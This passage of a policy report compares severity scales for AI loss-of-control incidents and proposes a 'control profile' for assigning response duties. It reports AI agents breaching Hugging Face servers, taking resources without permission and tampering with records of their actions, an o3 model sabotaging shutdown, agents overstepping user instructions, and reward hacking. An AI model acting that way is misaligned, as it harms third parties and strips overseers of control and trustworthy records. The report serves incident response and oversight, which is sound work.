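| Climb | Lose control one after another | Tries to stop the system and fails | Loses control | Active, if the system undermines control |
| Jump | Lose control together | Has no time to act | Loses control | Active, if the system undermines control |
| Gradual disempowerment | Keep control of their own systems | Keeps its formal powers | Loses influence over society | Passive |
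| Coup | Keep control, if they are the plotters | Loses control | Keeps control only through the plotters | Neither fits well |

The climb and the jump can also happen by accident. A confused purchasing agent with too many permissions might get quite far up the scale without deliberately undermining control. The coup is harder to place. According to the report, somebody could instruct a system to undermine control, which sounds active, but the system would still be under that person's control.

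*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* instead divides events into adversarial and accidental ones, and puts gradual disempowerment among the accidents. That description is fair, since nobody plans it, but the recommended response to accidents is a circuit breaker, which would work poorly here. Halting the AI systems a society depends on would stop its payments and food deliveries without giving people back the skills to run them.

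### A society can be exposed before any party loses control

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" that could come before a loss of control, whether the loss moves up through the tiers or skips the lower ones. A society is in this state once advanced AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control if something set them off. No party has lost control yet, so this condition would have no grade on the five-tier scale.

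They expect societies to drift into this condition because AI systems keep getting more capable, and companies and governments have growing incentives to use them in important places and give them wider permissions. In the office, the company might first let the agent compare prices, then place orders, pay invoices, and finally negotiate contracts. Each step saves money, and the company becomes vulnerable without anyone deciding that it should.

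Misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals people didn't intend, could then set off an event. So could a malfunction, even if researchers had solved misalignment. Stix and colleagues doubt that anyone can rule out both, so they conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. They recommend holding the vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can do and emergency plans.

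A serious event is close to inevitable only if the yearly risk stays well above zero. If a vulnerable society has a 1% chance of such an event every year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. But if its safeguards improve so quickly that the yearly chance halves each year, the total chance never exceeds 2%. Whether safeguards can improve faster than AI systems gain capabilities and permissions is an open question.

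The argument doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues leave out of their study because it is so uncertain. It applies fairly well to coups, since an AI system with broad permissions in an army or ministry is also useful to anyone who wants to misuse it.

### What the evidence supports

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that an AI system might need to escape human control. The properties are agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training), persuasion, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how people score its work), self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. Some studies covered more than one property, so the review includes 25 assessments.

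Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all the important aspects of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. A study that clearly failed on any of these counted as speculative. A study that passed most of them only with reservations counted as weak evidence for or against the property.

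Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". They rated autonomous replication speculative because the two studies of it disagreed, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, weakly implausible. The last rating is surprising, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues gave less weight to such findings because a model might remember test questions from its training data. The rating is also the least stable of the eight, ranging from "highly implausible" with strict scoring to "weakly plausible" with generous scoring.

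Overall, Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control as "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious limitations. The rating doesn't estimate probability or imply that the risk is small. The researchers were not fully convinced that the findings of any of the 19 studies would hold in the real world. In one study, 16 models faced staged crises in which they could protect their goals only by doing something harmful. A model that does harm in such a test may be trying to preserve itself, or it may just be solving the problem it was given. The researchers add that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties might itself be irresponsible.

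The rating applies only to part of the climb and the jump, because the study covers only active loss of control by power-seeking systems. Uuk and colleagues also looked at what AI systems can do, not how well governments respond, so even strong evidence that a model could deceive its developer would not show that a state would fail to stop it.

Their search for studies ended in August 2025, so the rating reflects models released up to mid-2025 and none of the incidents of 2026. Those incidents are most useful for judging realism, because the July attack and the October coding jobs are better evidence of agency and reward hacking in real conditions than a staged crisis.

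But incidents are poor experiments, because nobody can rerun the events of July with one condition changed, and investigators still disagree about to what extent the agents had goals beyond their tasks. Uuk and colleagues published their scoring rules in full, so other researchers could apply them to the better-documented incidents. We would expect the incidents to score higher on realism, but doubts to remain about which property each one demonstrates. None of the incidents reached tier 4, so they add almost nothing to what we know about it.

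They also provide very little evidence about gradual disempowerment, which would not produce such incidents. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking it with other figures, such as the share of GDP that goes to human labour, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. The labour share is the easiest place to start because statisticians already measure it, but a fall in it would not show whether workers could still vote to reverse the change.

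## Do other severity scales do better, and which of them tells people who must act?

The five tiers don't cover how much harm an event does, what danger it signals or how people should respond. Other published scales grade those things, and they rank the same incidents very differently. Only one, a British system for grading cyber attacks, names the body that leads the response at each grade.

### Grading by harm

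Stix and colleagues sort events into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

They don't think a deviation should count as loss of control at all. One of their examples is OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something when its user had only told it to find the cheapest option. The EU Code's wording could cover this, but they argue that its drafters probably didn't intend it to.

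To find out what researchers mean by loss of control, one team reviewed 130 works and drew 40 scenarios from them. The team kept the 12 that had enough detail to estimate the cost of the outcome, using existing estimates for six and its own rough calculations for the other six. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

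They placed each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, not to standing the fallen ones up again. They used economic impact as a proxy for both, on the grounds that worse disasters and longer ones both tend to cost more. The position on either axis is:

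position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

On this formula, a $20 loss scores 9, a $1 million loss scores 41 and a $550 trillion loss scores 100. Doubling the loss adds only about two points.

Stix and colleagues put the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. They started from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and adjusted that figure for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation.

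They infer from this that small events don't count as loss of control as the term is used in the literature. The inference is weak, because people who write scenarios mostly write about disasters. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so a $10 billion threshold would fit them equally well. The same US assessment also used a much lower threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure.

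The scale has a bigger problem with persistence. Because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line, and the graph can't show an event that is mild but hard to stop. The paper-buying system that nobody could switch off would fit none of the three degrees. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect proxy, and suggest that later researchers measure health or wellbeing instead.

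The degrees give some guidance on who should act, since a bounded event is by definition large enough to concern a national government. *The Loss of Control Playbook* adds that different legal duties and responses suit each degree. But calling an event a deviation doesn't identify who should act, and nearly every event so far has been a deviation.

### Grading by warning signs or by the response needed

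Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, grade the evidence that loss of control may be coming. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, and borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. An indicator is a type of behaviour that would signal trouble, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour is happening. They propose seven indicators:

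- scheming;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people in charge;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown;
- acquiring resources without permission;
- goal misgeneralisation;
- drift, in which a system gradually becomes less aligned while in use.

The number and pattern of indications then determine a warning level.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
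| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms compromised, corrective measures failing and harm at scale |

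These levels mostly describe the state of the world, much like the UK's terrorism threat levels, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite as a model. The researchers don't say which level we are at now, and readers could easily disagree about how to apply their indicators. For example, they cite a study of more than 7,700 AI-generated files, about 12% of which contained security vulnerabilities, and treat insecure code as a case of goal misgeneralisation. If ordinary bugs count, incidents are already widespread, and the level is higher than it would be if only behaviour that looks deliberate counted, such as OpenAI's o3 model sabotaging a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 laboratory trials.

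A warning level is most useful before anything has gone badly wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, with too little time left to contain them. They hope companies and policymakers will use the levels to agree on responses in advance, but the levels don't include a list of who does what.

Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* starts from the response instead. It has three classes, which depend on how far people would have to restrict the infrastructure that AI systems run on:

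- Class 0 needs no significant restrictions, and people can deal with it inside a single facility;
- Class 1 needs significant ones, such as shutting down cloud regions, cutting networks or recalling robots;
- Class 2 needs a widespread emergency shutdown, possibly including electricity.

For accidents, the response is a set of circuit-breakers. Within an organisation, these are kill switches, limits on how fast a system can make decisions, and points at which a person must approve the next step. A government would need legal authority to order shutdowns across whole sectors, and networks it could divide quickly. Globally, several countries would shut systems down at the same time under rules they had already negotiated. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

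If a system is actively working against people, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in deliberate steps, with more senior decision-makers authorising each successive step. Nobody should relax a step until they have verified that the threat is gone. The most drastic steps need the highest political authority, since cutting the power could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

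This scheme comes closer to identifying who must act, because it classes events by the measures they merit, and some measures, such as dividing a national network, are beyond an office manager's power. But an event is in Class 1 if it merits Class 1 measures, which is circular, because somebody has to decide on the response before assigning the grade. The scheme is also meant only for catastrophes, so it offers little help with the incidents recorded so far.

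### Grading by who is hit

The closest precedent for a scale ordered by party is the UK National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) system, which grades cyber attacks mainly by who suffers them. Its categories are numbered in the opposite order to the five tiers, so Category 1 is the worst. According to NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, the framework dates from 2018 and applies equally to government, charities, schools, small businesses and individuals.

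Jersey Evening Post's *Cyber security agencies overhaul grading system for online attacks* gives the 2018 launch definitions of the top three categories. The best accounts of who leads the response to those three also date from the launch. The New Statesman (2018) reported that in a national emergency the Cabinet Office would provide strategic leadership and the NCSC would coordinate the response across government. Enterprise Times' *NCSC implements new cyber incident priority framework* (2018) reported that the NCSC was in charge of Categories 2 and 3. For the lower three categories, according to the Local Government Association's *Reporting to the NCSC*, the NCSC typically passes the details to the National Crime Agency, which chooses a regional unit or local police force to lead any criminal investigation.

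| Category | Who is hit | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1, national cyber emergency | The country, through sustained disruption of essential services or a threat to national security | Cabinet Office, with the NCSC coordinating |
| 2, highly significant | Central government or a large part of the population | NCSC |
| 3, significant | A large organisation or local government | NCSC |
| 4, substantial, and 5, moderate | Typically medium-sized or small organisations | Regional unit or local police, with NCSC guidance |
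| 6, localised | An individual, or a smaller business with early signs of an attack | Local police, or automated advice alone |

The NCSC and law enforcement assess an incident's category, not the organisation under attack. They can change it as the effects become clearer, which may bring in more departments or fewer. Because the victim doesn't make this assessment, the Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure* leaves a fuller description of the categories out of its guidance. The NCSC's *Incident management* notes that the NCSC often knows about an incident before the victim does, and supports victims directly.

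A system like this would have been useful to Services Australia, which waited 84 days to hear about the agent in its Medicare portal. But knowing who has been hit doesn't tell us who can stop the attack. There may be nobody to call when the attacker is a criminal abroad, but when it is an AI agent, a company can often shut it down. The NCSC's categories don't account for that company.

### Two events on five scales

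The table gives grades for two incidents: a personal agent's removal of a stranger from a gym waiting list to make room for its user, and the Hugging Face breach. Neither happened in the UK, so the last row shows how the NCSC might grade similar events there.

| Scale | Gym waiting list | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Five-tier scale | Tier 1 | Tier 3 |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation, on the losses reported so far |
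| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Level 2, if it shows an indicator at all | Level 4 |
| *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* | Not a catastrophe; otherwise Class 0 | Not a catastrophe; otherwise Class 0 |
| NCSC | Category 6, if it counts as a cyber attack | Category 3 or 4, depending on the victim's size and the impact |

The scales roughly agree about the gym because the event was small in every respect. One person lost control of one agent, one stranger lost a place in a class, and the gym could probably have fixed the problem in a minute.

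The two scales grade the Hugging Face breach very differently. On Stix and colleagues' scale it is a deviation, because nothing in the published accounts suggests losses anywhere near $1.4 billion. On the other it reaches Level 4, because the agents acquired resources without permission, tampered with records of what they had done and caused measurable harm. Both grades are reasonable, since the damage was modest but the behaviour could do far more next time. Stix and colleagues say that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for something worse, but their lowest degree doesn't separate these from other deviations.

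Level 1 requires the indications to have appeared *exclusively* in research or tests. The breach began in a controlled test, which is an argument for Level 1, but Hugging Face's production servers were not part of OpenAI's test.

Class 0 and tier 3 conflict for a different reason. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but once it knew about them, it could stop them without anyone restricting critical infrastructure, so the class is 0. The tier is 3 because of how long OpenAI took to find out. If the agents had copied themselves to cloud servers in several countries, the class would have risen to 1 or 2, while the tier might have stayed at 3.

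The NCSC's grade depends on the victim. If the same agents had broken into a village bakery's website, the category would have dropped to 4 or lower, even though OpenAI would have lost the same amount of control.

Another oddity of the Institute for Security and Technology's levels is that an event's grade can depend on other events. The gym case is at Level 2 only while incidents of its kind are isolated. If a thousand other agents had removed strangers from waiting lists that month, the gym case would be part of a Level 3 pattern. Grading this way makes sense for a warning system but not for a record of one incident.

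All of these scales, including the five-tier one, are poor at registering a catastrophe for one person. Suppose the agent had removed a stranger from a kidney waiting list, and the stranger died. The event would still be tier 1, because only the user lost control. It would still be a deviation, because economists value one life at less than $1.4 billion. It would probably be Class 0 and, as an attack on an individual, Category 6. Only the warning level might rise, because measurable harm is one of the signs of Level 4.

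### What should a grade trigger?

After an incident, people have to decide who should stop the system and who needs to hear about it. One number isn't enough to decide both, because the first depends on who still has control and the second mostly on who has been affected. At the gym, the agent's owner might have been able to stop it, but the stranger most needed to know.

US federal guidance links severity to action but doesn't provide a common scale. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) recommends that organisations establish criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses before any occur, and says that an incident's severity may determine which of the practices apply. It leaves the scores themselves to future work, mentioning only that severity could depend on what the agents did and how far they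 affected internal or external systems. Until a common scale exists, two companies could both follow the guidance and score the same incident differently.

Participants in NIST's May workshop discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents and common formats for reporting them, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering an update to its main incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A severity scale would fit best in the second part, because an AI purchasing agent may overspend without breaching anyone's security.

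The last three of the ten practices concern who should be told. National Law Review summarises them:

- operators should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding;
- they should meet their legal duties to report to government, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about the unsanctioned actions and the reasons for them;
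- they should share information with the public, which The Vanguard USA reports should happen "as early as feasible" where appropriate.

Another practice recommends a channel through which affected third parties can report incidents to the operator. Together these practices cover the right people. The provision about intermediate targets is particularly good, since in the Hugging Face breach it would include JFrog, whose package-server software the agents exploited on their way out.

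Ariel Parnes, the Mitiga co-founder who wrote the TechRadar opinion piece, still thinks the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies wrote mainly for the organisations that run the agents, so nearly every step starts with the operator, who must notice the incident, work out whom it affected and decide to tell them. Because the practices are voluntary, a victim can't insist on any of them.

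The reporting channel has a similar weakness, because victims can use it only after finding out whose agent was responsible. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked but not that it should contact OpenAI. We think Parnes's criticism is fair, although it applies more to how the guidance works in practice than to what it asks for. An operator that promptly followed every recommendation would serve victims well.

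Victims of AI incidents have nobody whose job is to act for them. In the UK, the NCSC does roughly that job for victims of cyberattacks. It can grade an incident, contact the victim and bring in the police without waiting for the attacker to confess. An equivalent for AI incidents would also need to be able to ask the large developers, in confidence, whether an unexplained attack matched anything in their logs.

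### A control profile

A single grade also encourages people to fill gaps with guesses. For example, US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an older American tool for scoring cyber incidents, combines the options a person selects for several factors into one score. Each factor counts as zero until the person selects an option, and the tool warns that the score isn't accurate until every choice has been made. Companies often publish very little about AI incidents, so a score that treated missing facts as zeros would be lowest for the developers who disclosed least.

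We suggest a control profile instead. We devised it ourselves, no agency or company uses it, and nobody has tested it on a register. A profile has one row for each organisation, with all its roles listed together, so OpenAI's failure in July appears once rather than three times. Each row gets one of six entries: *kept*, *lapse*, *lost*, *had none*, *no role* or *unknown*. *Had none* means the organisation had no control to begin with, and *no role* means the event never tested its control.

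The profile also records separately whether each party could see what the system was doing and whether that party could stop it. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes two similar criteria for AI incidents, observability and controllability. It warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far more than they need to.

Here is the first part of a profile for the Hugging Face breach, covering control over the agents.

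| Party | Could it see them? | Could it stop them? | Entry | Who restored control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as user, deployer and developer | Not until the alert on 19 July | Yes, once it knew | Lost, for about 11 days | OpenAI |
| US government | Knew of an attack, not whose agents were responsible | Untested | No role | – |
| Humanity collectively | Knew from 16 July that somebody had attacked Hugging Face | Untested | No role | – |

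The 11 days start on 8 July, when the agents returned to the internet. The second part of the profile lists what outside parties lost.

| Outside party | What it lost | Who noticed | When it learned the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Control of 41 servers, some credentials and the secrecy of four code repositories | Hugging Face | About 20 July |
| JFrog | Nothing reported, but agents exploited flaws in its software | Unknown | Unknown |
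| Hugging Face users with exposed credentials | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Harm and duration go in entries of their own:

- *Harm:* stolen code and credentials, with no known injuries. The total cost is unknown.
- *Length of the attack:* 11 to 13 July.
- *Can it be undone?* Hugging Face could replace the credentials, but nobody can make the copied code secret again.
- *Was a person directing the agents to attack?* No.
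- *When did the threat end?* OpenAI shut down the last known version of the research model on 29 July.

The entry on whether the harm can be undone fills a gap in Stix and colleagues' definition of persistence. Copied code is probably the most lasting part of the event for Hugging Face, but it isn't a persistent harm under their definition because the copying has stopped.

### How people would use it

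While an event is under way, most of these entries can wait. The first entry to fill in is who is able and willing to stop the system, because that person should be called first. If several people qualify, the first call should go to whoever can act fastest. This avoids calling someone who stole the model's weights, who has control but doesn't want to help, or going to the government about an agent that the company's own administrator could suspend.

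The operator should directly notify every outside party in the second table, starting with those who can still limit their losses. It should also tell a government if an outside party has been affected, or if no willing party can stop the system. Eurasia Review's advice to cut the agent's permissions applies while the agent is still running and it is unknown whether a party has control.

In the gym case, the profile would have one row for the agent's owner and one for the stranger, with a note that the gym could restore the booking. The obvious next step is to call the gym, but none of the five scales would lead a reader to do that.

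On 16 July, Hugging Face could have completed only its own row and part of the entry for harm. The rows for control would all have read "unknown", which would at least have shown that the most urgent task was to find out who was running the agents. If Hugging Face had sent this profile to the reporting channels of all the large developers, someone at OpenAI might have checked the company's own test runs before the alert three days later.

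### What the profile costs

Writing a profile takes longer than assigning a tier. Anyone with the basic facts can grade the Hugging Face breach as tier 3 in a minute, but the two tables above depend on dates and details that OpenAI and outside investigators needed weeks to establish. A register with 300 new incidents a month could not profile them all, but it could sort the reports by tier and write profiles only for events that affected an outside party or got past the deployer.

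It also depends on the developer's cooperation. Companies seldom publish a full account of the root cause, so most profiles would have several rows marked "unknown". Marking them that way is more honest than guessing a tier, but it isn't much use to someone who has to decide what to do.

Contracts and laws could improve incident reporting. The NIST workshop found that contracts need stronger terms on vendors' responsibilities and on notifying customers of incidents. A company that buys an AI agent could require the vendor to complete its row within a fixed number of days. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents. Neither measure would do much to help a stranger on a waiting list, who has no contract with anyone involved.

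Another drawback is that a profile isn't a single number. With six possible entries for each of the five parties on the scale, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible profiles, even before we add the outside parties, and no obvious way to rank them. A minister can't announce that incidents have risen from one profile to another, and an insurer can't write a policy that pays out above a certain profile. People who need a number will make one up, so it may be better to publish the tier and the harm alongside the profile.

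Companies might also understate the loss of control in their own rows. OpenAI could call the July incident a lapse because it eventually stopped the agents, while Hugging Face would surely call it a loss. Each party could fill in its own row and cite its evidence, and a public body could settle disagreements, much as the NCSC and the police, rather than the organisation involved, decide an incident's category. In the United States, no agency has yet taken on that job for AI incidents.
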